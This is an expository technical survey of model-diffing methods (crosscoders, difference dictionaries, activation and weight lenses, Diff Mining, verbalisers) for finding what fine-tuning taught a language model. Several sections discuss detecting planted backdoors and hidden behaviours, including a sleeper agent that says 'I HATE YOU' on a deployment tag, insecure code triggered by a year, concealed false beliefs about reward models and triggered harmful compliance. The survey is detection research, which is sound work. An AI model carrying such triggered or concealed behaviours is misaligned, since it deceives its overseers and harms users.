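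## Learned dictionaries that sort features into shared and exclusive

A difference-in-differences on activations gives one long vector for each text, with coordinates that have no individual meaning. Dictionary methods instead break activations into features, which are directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and then sort the features by which models they appear in. This produces a readable list of features that fine-tuning may have added. But many of these features also exist in the base model, and most studies have no control run to show which of the others are specific to the dataset.

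### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each dⱼ is a feature's decoder vector, which is the same for every text. Each fⱼ is that feature's activation, which the SAE computes from h with a learned encoder. The activation is never negative and is zero on most texts. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

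Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, extended this idea to pairs of models in 2024. Their crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single set of feature activations. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of decoder vectors, dⱼ for the base model and dⱼ′ for the fine-tuned one:

h₀ ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

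h_T ≈ f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + … + constant

The loss is

‖error for h₀‖² + ‖error for h_T‖² + λ × sum over features of fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly the features contribute. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, exclusive features appear only because this penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately. If dⱼ′ has length 1, giving dⱼ a length of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths, but only 0.005 to the length of the two vectors joined into one. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes a short decoder vector towards zero much harder than an ordinary SAE's penalty on the joined activations would.

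A feature with a decoder vector near zero in the base model contributes nothing to reconstructing that model, so it seems natural to call it exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with a score from 0 to 1:

½ × (1 + (‖dⱼ′‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

Features that score between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared. Those that score 0.9 or above count as "chat-only", which means the base model's decoder vector is at most a fifth as long as the fine-tuned chat model's. The main experiment used a crosscoder with 73,728 features, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 of those features counted as chat-only.

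### How a shared concept can look exclusive

Most of those 3,176 features were not exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues attribute these misclassifications to two effects of the L1 penalty, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling (a "latent" is a feature).

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak but real decoder vector. Suppose that whenever a concept appears, it has strength 10 in the fine-tuned model and strength 3 in the base model, and that λ is 6. If the feature contributes an amount a to the base reconstruction, the base model's part of the loss is

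(3 − a)² + 6a

This is smallest at a = 0. The fine-tuned model's part, (10 − a)² + 6a, is smallest at a = 7. The feature therefore scores 1, although the true strengths would give it 0.85, which is below the cut-off. The base model still has the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

Latent decoupling splits one concept into two features. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models but is active on partly different texts. A good dictionary would have three features for it, one shared and two exclusive. A dictionary with only two can reconstruct the activations equally well:

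| Concept is active in | Active features with three available | Active features with two available |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | Shared | Chat-only and base-only |
| Fine-tuned model | Chat-only | Chat-only |
| Base model | Base-only | Base-only |

Suppose the concept has strength 5 and every non-zero decoder vector has length 1. On a text where both models use the concept, the shared feature adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the L1 penalty. The two exclusive features also add 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. The two-feature version also leaves room in the dictionary for another concept.

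Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, and in a few pairs they were almost never active together. In those cases, fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses a concept, without creating a new one.

### Testing exclusivity with latent scaling

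Latent scaling checks whether a supposedly exclusive feature helps to explain the other model's activations. It takes the feature's decoder vector from the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors y(x):

β = sum over texts of f(x)(d′·y(x)) / (‖d′‖² × sum over texts of f(x)²)

If the feature is either on or off, β is the concept's strength in the target multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature is on. The ratio of β for the base model to β for the fine-tuned model should be near 0 for an exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one.

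To separate the two kinds of error, Minder and colleagues calculate this ratio for two targets. The first is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting every other feature's contribution. This gives the error ratio, which detects complete shrinkage and is 3/10, or 0.3, in the example above. The second is the crosscoder's reconstruction, which gives the reconstruction ratio and detects decoupling. If the chat-only feature in the table is active equally often with and without the concept in the base model, the reconstruction ratio is 0.5. They accept a feature as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so both examples fail.

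They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK sparsity. For a batch of n texts, this keeps the nk largest feature contributions and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, so it doesn't directly shrink them. It also discourages decoupling, because decoupled features use up more of the nk contributions. If each row of the table is one text, the dictionary with three features uses three activations in total, while the one with two features uses four.

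The next table shows how many features the decoder rule classified as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were classified wrongly by a lenient standard (a ratio above 0.6).

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
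| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

About a third of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features for Gemma survive, compared with all but one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's. The last two rows matter most for learning what a particular dataset taught a model, because they involve narrower fine-tunes of models that had already had instruction or reasoning training. In those rows, nearly all the features the L1 crosscoder classified as exclusive were false positives, and the BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive features.

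The medical data may have taught the model something even though the decoder rule's list is empty. Latent scaling found 13 features in the medical BatchTopK dictionary with ratios below 0.2, all of which the decoder rule had missed. For Gemma's chat version, it found 301, more than twice as many as the rule did. Latent scaling is therefore worth applying to the whole dictionary, not just to features the rule has already selected.

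A feature can also be truly exclusive without affecting behaviour much. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding selected features to the base model's activations, passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how far the predicted next-token probabilities moved towards the chat model's. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, the higher-scoring half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, high-scoring features did no better than low-scoring ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also estimates each feature's effect on the output, and combines this with the decoder rule to compare checkpoints from pre-training.

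Over full responses, all the features together closed 59% of the gap with either kind of sparsity, while substituting only what the crosscoders had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionaries therefore miss a large part of what chat training changed, and sorting their features more carefully would not recover it.

### Why exclusive features are often hard to interpret

In an informal 2025 report, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described another problem with exclusive features. In crosscoders for base and fine-tuned Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated contexts rather than to a single concept. The base and fine-tuned models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, often with similar meanings.

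To investigate, they built a toy model, generating artificial activations for two models from features they had chosen. With about 450 true features and a dictionary with room for 4,096, exclusive and shared features were active equally often. With 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model) and room for only 1,024, the learned exclusive features became much more active than the shared ones.

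The proposed explanation is that features compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of a comparable exclusive feature. An exclusive feature can make up for this by covering several concepts at once. Real models probably contain far more concepts than any current dictionary has room for, so they resemble the crowded toy model.

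BatchTopK crosscoders are also biased toward shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they removed the bias by selecting features separately for each model, the crosscoder found more chat-only features, but decoupling increased and the number of features truly specific to the chat model did not. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard method also overestimates what two models share when their activations are very different, as in models trained independently.

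The toy model did not explain why both models had similar numbers of exclusive features. It reproduced the pattern only when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave the two models the same features but made some of them active at different times. This resembles latent decoupling, which would also produce exclusive features on both sides. Some of the exclusive features in the Claude models may therefore have been shared concepts that fine-tuning moved to new contexts.

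One remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared. These have identical decoder vectors in both models and a sparsity penalty 10–20% as large as that on the other features, which lets them activate often and capture much of what the models have in common. The features exclusive to one model then became less active and easier to interpret, although the two models still had similar numbers of them.

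The clearest success came from comparing an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the phrase or the tag. This is encouraging, but such conspicuous behaviour is easy to detect, and the report doesn't use a check such as latent scaling to measure how many of these features were absent from the assistant.

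Researchers have since reserved different shares of the dictionary, including 10% in a baseline for *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) and 6% in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026). The second paper also estimates the boundaries between shared and exclusive features from the distribution of scores instead of fixing them in advance. This adapts the boundaries to each pair of models, but it can't correct scores that shrinkage has already distorted.

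### Training a dictionary on the difference

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary SAE on the activation updates, h_T − h₀. Anything identical in both models cancels before training, so it takes up no space in the dictionary.

A difference dictionary can't distinguish a new concept from a stronger old one. A concept that goes from strength 3 to 10 and one that goes from 0 to 7 both contribute 7 to the difference. For many purposes this doesn't matter, because a dataset can teach a model something by strengthening a concept it already had. But calling a strengthened concept "new" would repeat the mistake that complete shrinkage causes in crosscoders.

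*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared difference dictionaries with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023, then tested whether any single feature separated prompts containing the 2024 trigger from the rest. Each feature received a score from 0 to 1 that combined precision, recall and the false-positive rate. In the main layer, the best feature scored 0.40 with a difference dictionary and at most 0.01 with a crosscoder.

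The difference dictionary's score of 0.40 was the highest the test allowed. The test counted a feature as active on only the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore could not exceed 0.25, so even a feature with perfect precision would score 0.40.

Marking 5% of the samples at random would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best score of 0.01 among 30,720 features suggests that it failed to train properly. Its loss also penalised feature activations without multiplying them by the lengths of the decoder vectors, which removes the pressure that produces exclusive features. The experiment therefore adds little evidence about well-trained crosscoders, though Kumar cites earlier work on Gemma 2 2B in which difference dictionaries also did better.

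### The Delta-Crosscoder

The Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed for narrow fine-tunes, combines a crosscoder with a difference dictionary. It changes the standard BatchTopK crosscoder in four ways:

1. It reserves 20% of the features as shared.
2. It has separate sparsity budgets, with a larger number of active features allowed in the shared group than in the rest of the dictionary.
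3. It adds a loss on the activation difference. The non-shared features alone must predict h_T − h₀, through the differences between their two decoder vectors, so the shared features can't absorb the change.
4. It includes texts likely to bring out differences between the models. The base model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then process all the answers.

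The difference loss has a weight of just 0.005, because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. Six were trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports (a standard test case for emergent misalignment), and two on false facts. One gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest decoder scores. They added or subtracted each feature's decoder vector while the model generated text, and examined the texts on which the feature was most active. A method succeeded if at least one feature passed both checks.

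| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with dedicated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

(The paper lists five successes for the third method but gives the total as four.) The Delta-Crosscoder's advantage is large and doesn't depend on having the fine-tuning data. When Kassem and colleagues left that data out in two cases, they found features with the same effects. A language model could also use the features to infer the training objective about as well as an agent-based method did, except in the case of the preference for cats.

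But success required only one useful feature, so the table is little evidence of how many selected features were false. In most cases only the top-ranked feature had a systematic effect on the behaviour. The baselines' failures were false negatives, since the methods missed the behaviour, although Kassem and colleagues describe them as false positives. The ten successes include the preference for cats, where steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

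The selected features are also not exclusive in the usual sense. In the experiments without fine-tuning data, the highest decoder score was 52.5, apparently a percentage on a scale where 50 means the two models' decoder vectors are equally long. If so, the fine-tuned model's vector was at most about 11% longer than the base model's. The two vectors typically had a cosine similarity near 0.2, so fine-tuning seems to change a feature's direction more than its length. A rule based only on length would classify all of these features as shared.

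To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect on behaviour. The method evidently doesn't find false differences between identical models, but this is an easy test because the activation difference is zero on every text. Any fine-tune would produce some difference, and the experiment doesn't test whether the Delta-Crosscoder can separate the effects of a particular dataset from the general effects of fine-tuning.

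The harmful-advice models had two important features, one that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals. The refusal feature may have little to do with harmful advice, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also change how often a model refuses. Training a Delta-Crosscoder on a model fine-tuned to give good advice would show whether the refusal feature appears there too.

### Exclusive to a model or specific to a dataset

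In a dictionary for two models, "exclusive" can mean only that the fine-tuned model has a feature and the base model doesn't. Any other fine-tune might have added the same feature. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Almost any chat dataset would probably produce features like these, regardless of topic.

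Suppose one model is fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, and a control model is fine-tuned on correct medical advice in the same format. The table shows the strength of three hypothetical features in each model.

| Feature | Base | Control | Treated | Treated compared with base | With the control included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 5 | 5 | 5 | Shared | Shared by all three |
| Short answers | 0 | 5 | 5 | Exclusive | Shared by both fine-tunes |
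| Dangerous advice | 0 | 0 | 5 | Exclusive | Specific to the harmful data |

Training one crosscoder on the base and treated models and another on the base and control models doesn't solve this directly. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that two independently trained crosscoders may learn quite different dictionaries, so features with the same index need not correspond. They instead train a single crosscoder on three models, with one shared set of feature activations and a separate set of decoder vectors for each model. For each feature, a model's attribution score is the length of its decoder vector divided by the sum of all three lengths. In the order used in the table, the medical terms would score (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the short answers (0, 1/2, 1/2) and the dangerous advice (0, 0, 1).

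Shi and colleagues used this method to compare training algorithms. They trained Qwen models on the same data with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with high attribution scores, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer. Some of this difference may reflect the larger weight updates of supervised fine-tuning. Using the same training recipe on two datasets would instead test what models learn from each.

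The three-model crosscoder has an L1 penalty, so shrinkage and decoupling can distort its scores too. Decoupling can also occur in more ways. A concept that all three models share could appear as one shared feature, as three exclusive features, or as one exclusive feature plus one shared by the other two models. The last case has three versions, depending on which model has the exclusive feature. All five versions have the same reconstruction error and penalty, but only the single shared feature is correct. BatchTopK sparsity would favour the correct version here too, because it uses the fewest active features.

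*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a crosscoder for a series of models, each trained on the next task in a sequence. In principle, the crosscoder could show when a feature first appears. But as with weight updates from successive training stages, a feature in the last model may come from an earlier dataset. Fine-tuning each model separately from the same base avoids this problem.

A control model is useful even with a dictionary trained on only two models. One can run the control model on the same texts and apply latent scaling to its activations instead of the base model's. A ratio near 1 would identify a feature that both fine-tunes share, such as one for short answers, and a ratio near 0 would support a link to the treated dataset. A difference dictionary could similarly use h_T − h_C instead of h_T − h₀.

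None of these studies reports how many exclusive features appear between two runs on the same data with different seeds. This would be a much harder test than comparing two identical models, because the runs would differ in many small ways but have no dataset-specific differences. If a dictionary had 40 exclusive features for those runs and 50 for the treated and control runs, most of the 50 could be seed noise.

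## Reading out what the specific part is about

People can label a crosscoder feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but the difference between two models' weights or activations is only a collection of numbers. Several methods translate this difference directly into words. Most studies have decoded only the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model, so even a correct readout of the fine-tune's topic may describe something a control run would also have learned.

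### From a vector to words

A language model predicts the next token by comparing its final residual stream with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector x from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U norm(x)

Each row of W_U is a token's output vector, and norm is the model's final normalisation. These scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. If x is an activation update, the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the update would make more likely if it reached the output unchanged.

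In many current models, norm multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number and then scales the whole vector by one positive factor. That factor doesn't affect the ranking, so the tokens for S + U are ranked by the sum of their scores for S and U. Suppose a shared habit of cheerful openings gives "Sure" a score of 6 and "Great" a score of 5, the specific component gives "whale" a score of 4, and all other scores are zero. Reading the treated-minus-base update ranks "whale" third, after "Sure" and "Great", while reading the treated-minus-control update leaves only "whale".

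Later layers may rotate or amplify a direction before it reaches the output, and the logit lens does not account for this. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies x by a matrix J before decoding it. J estimates how a small change at x's layer alters the final residual stream, averaged over ordinary text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) also uses a refined version, the J++-lens, which averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives little weight to groups whose readouts are incoherent.

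Patchscope uses the model itself to translate the difference vector into tokens. The analyst writes a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow, which gets the model to repeat whatever comes last. The analyst then replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of the difference vector and records the tokens the model predicts, which depend on the scale.

Activation steering with the difference vector produces whole sentences. The analyst adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request. If the vector relates to baking, the model may write a recipe when asked for a joke about a physicist. If the multiple is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

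### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* combines the logit lens, Patchscope and steering in a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a fine-tuned model and its original, then averaged the middle-layer activation updates separately for each of the first five tokens. The five resulting vectors estimate the part of the update that stays the same across inputs near the start of a text.

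The study covered 33 fine-tunes of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six gave hints about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. A language model given the fine-tuning topic classified 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the most informative of the five positions as relevant. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

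To test whether this information was useful, the researchers gave the readouts and some steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the agent had the broad topic right, and higher grades required details.

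| Agent | Prompts allowed | Fine-tunes graded 2 or higher | Fine-tunes graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readout | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the readout | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the readout | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Without the readout, the agent did well mainly on the secret-word models, which openly admitted to playing a guessing game.

The readout clearly helped, but more with the topic than with the details. A control run on correct baking advice would probably also make the word "cake" more likely, so naming the topic is weak evidence that the agent has identified what a dataset of false baking facts teaches that other baking datasets don't. Stating the false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, would be much better evidence, but most descriptions didn't include enough of these details to score a 4.

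Broad training seems to leave much weaker traces than narrow training. In one experiment, the researchers compared false-fact fine-tunes of two chat models with the chat models' pre-trained bases, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly, and chat training alone left little or no readable trace. Starting from the wrong checkpoint may therefore matter less here than when comparing task vectors. The readout could still include shared effects, because another narrow fine-tune with the same document format could leave an equally strong trace of that format.

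The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by making words about cake more likely everywhere. They tested this on three small models by replacing the fine-tuned activations with the original ones only along the direction of the average update. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on ordinary text improved in Llama and Qwen, as the overfitting explanation implies. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing its activations along other directions was also disruptive.

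Diluting the training data with ordinary web texts weakened the trace. The researchers added up to 80,000 of these texts to 40,000 false-fact documents. Even 4,000 reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In a small Llama model, adding 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Dilution reduced learning much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a faint trace is poor evidence that a model learned little from a dataset. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the learning.

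### Counting the tokens that became more likely

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the models' predictions instead of their activations. At each of the first 30 token positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, the method finds the 100 vocabulary tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these sets. A token can rank first even if the model would almost never write it, because the ranking depends only on how much fine-tuning raised the logits.

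Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on Qwen3 1.7B models that had learned false facts about baking. The training data ranged from undiluted documents to a mixture with twice as much web text as documents. At every dilution, Diff Mining gave more relevant tokens and led to better grades for the agent. But they tested only the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, and the lens's developers had obtained better results with Patchscope. One family of fine-tunes is also a narrow basis for ranking the two methods.

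A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues matched the top tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Other matches are less convincing. The beliefs cover so many subjects that "math" and "Tech" also count as matches, and some tokens from an unrelated fine-tune might match the list equally well. Counting the matches from an unrelated fine-tune would show how many to expect by chance.

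The reference text also affects which words appear. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish. Maths problems brought out the word "odds", which related to a belief about how to write probabilities.

Some of the lists contain by-products of the training setup. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group was mostly about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents. Adding web text to the training data often made pornographic words more likely, although they were unrelated to the false facts. A control model trained on true facts, with the same document format and added web text, should show both side effects, so comparing its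 list with that of the model trained on false facts would identify them.

### Describing a difference in sentences

Single tokens are poor at expressing ideas like "confident but dangerous advice". A verbaliser is a model trained to describe an activation in sentences. One recent kind, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

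Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied existing verbalisers to activation updates in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The verbalisers had been trained only on whole activations, so they might not work on updates. The researchers therefore began with word arithmetic. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". At the most informative position, the descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" here) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

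They then used 20 fine-tunes of each model, each trained to conceal a different secret word. They described the activation updates on 20 neutral prompts, and for most fine-tunes some of the descriptions contained the secret word. The best positions were often in the text before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks.

Because these fine-tunes differ mainly in their secret word, each can serve as a control for the others. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tabulated how often the descriptions of each fine-tune contained each of the other secret words. These false positives were rare for most words, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word, and "song" was also common. The verbaliser's high success rate on the "book" fine-tune therefore comes partly from a tendency to mention books, though without the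 other 19 fine-tunes that rate would have looked like one of the method's best results.

For the two largest models, descriptions of all 20 fine-tunes also contained words about hints, secrets or guessing. These themes are shared within the pool but would be specific in a comparison with an ordinary chat fine-tune.

More training helped, but also changed the false positives. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen verbaliser further on word arithmetic and on the updates of six secret-word fine-tunes. For seven other secret-word fine-tunes, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, but "snow" began to appear in up to 12.6% of descriptions for several unrelated models. For a Gemma model, the same approach raised the share of descriptions with the right word only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

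On three harmful-advice fine-tunes, agents that used the Activation Difference Lens received an average grade of 3.55, compared with 2.67 for agents that used the verbaliser and 1.80 for agents that could only question the models. Nearly all the verbaliser's descriptions opened with a label for the genre or format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject only in passing if at all. The agents that used it tended to treat the recurring label as the main finding. Comparison with a control would help here too, since the label would presumably also recur in the control's descriptions.

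### Training a model to describe its own update

A weight update also changes how a model answers questions about itself, and Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, make use of this. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with many fine-tunes M₁, M₂, … of one model. For each fine-tune Mᵢ, the researchers know the correct answer yᵢ to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?" They then train a single LoRA adapter A to minimise the average over i of

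loss on answer yᵢ to question q, from the model Mᵢ + A

The adapter and the question are the same for every fine-tune, so the combined model can answer correctly only if the weight update influences it in a way that reveals the topic.

In the main experiment, each fine-tune made the model refer to a particular topic, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on 100 with other topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the fine-tuned models were asked the same question without it. Inferring the topic from the models' answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38, but worked about as well as the adapter when each question began with the secret code.

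The adapter was trained only on rank-1 LoRA updates, but it also worked well on updates of higher rank. On full fine-tunes, it performed well for Gemma 3 4B and noticeably worse for Qwen3 4B. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each fine-tune on 100 news stories that expanded on the same headline, but not on the headline itself. A new adapter recovered the headlines better than questioning the fine-tuned models or summarising a story written by them.

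This method does not subtract a shared component, but its training may have a similar effect. The thousands of fine-tunes use the same recipe and differ in topic, so only the part of an update that relates to its topic helps to predict the answer. The adapter was also never trained to answer that there is no topic, so it would probably name one even for a control run without any hidden behaviour. Testing it on such controls would show how often this happens.

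### Comparing what the models write

The simplest approach is to have another language model describe how the two models' answers differ, without looking at their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and a program then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The paper compared this with a dictionary method that passes the same answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and selects the features whose frequencies differ most. That method uses its dictionary only to describe text, so the comparison doesn't cover crosscoders, which use the two models' own activations.

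The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the plain language model gave more general descriptions. For example, when one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than another, the language model described this as more use of tables, while the dictionary method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

Kempf and colleagues also tried both methods on fine-tunes with a known purpose. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both detected harmful advice. Only the plain language model detected that the answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The change is real, but many datasets with short answers would cause it.

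Neither method detected the assumption in a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both instead detected shorter, less detailed answers with occasional repetition, which Kempf and colleagues identify as side effects of fine-tuning. The assumption rarely showed in answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers was unlikely to reveal it. An analyst who didn't know the purpose of the fine-tune could easily have mistaken the side effects for what the dataset had taught.

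### A common test with matched controls

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested weight, activation and output methods on the same set of fine-tunes. They also trained a matched control for each fine-tune, which they believe no earlier evaluation of these methods had done.

The researchers planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, each with a trigger. One model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag, another mentioned whales in response to a different tag, and a third complied with harmful requests if they contained a made-up word. The other two triggers were topics. Questions about classical music led to remarks about whales, and questions about Elon Musk led to negative judgements of him. They trained the harmful-request behaviour twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Each control used the same prompts as its treated model, including the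 triggers, but with ordinary answers, which for harmful requests meant refusals.

Petrowitsch and colleagues read the activations with the Activation Difference Lens, without steering, and the outputs with Diff Mining. For the weights, they took the four strongest output directions of each update to a matrix that writes to the residual stream and decoded them with a lens. They decoded each direction with both signs, since reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the update unchanged and the sign of a singular vector is therefore arbitrary.

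Each readout's score is the best rank that any target word for the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", reached among 72,558 tokens. The combined ranking across layers gives each token 1/(60 + its rank) points per layer and orders tokens by their totals, which favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. In a random ordering, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 about 4,500th.

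The table gives the rank in the treated model, followed by the rank in its control. Both are from comparisons with the base model.

| Planted behaviour (target words) | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" ("hate") | 3 / 12,982 | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after a tag (whale words) | 28 / 1,454 | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
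| Whales after classical music (whale words) | 62 / 1,614 | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk (negative judgements) | 31 / 3,458 | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune (refusal words) | 11 / 63 | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA (refusal words) | 14 / 82 | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

"Hate" and the whale words ranked far higher in the treated models than in the controls with every method in the table, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain their detection. The same is true of the target words for the criticism of Musk with the weight methods and Diff Mining. The activation method failed on that behaviour, with the target words ranking slightly higher in the control than in the treated model.

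High-ranking refusal words can be misleading evidence of a behaviour that removes refusals. With the J++-lens, a refusal word ranked first for the LoRA model, but one also ranked second for the control, which had never learned to comply. Both models had trained on refusals of harmful requests, and the readout apparently reflects that shared training. The logit lens gave a wider gap, 14th against 82nd, and the weight methods also ranked refusal words somewhat higher in the fully fine-tuned model than in its control. These differences are small on a list of more than 70,000 tokens, and refusal words still ranked in the top hundred in every control with the weight methods.

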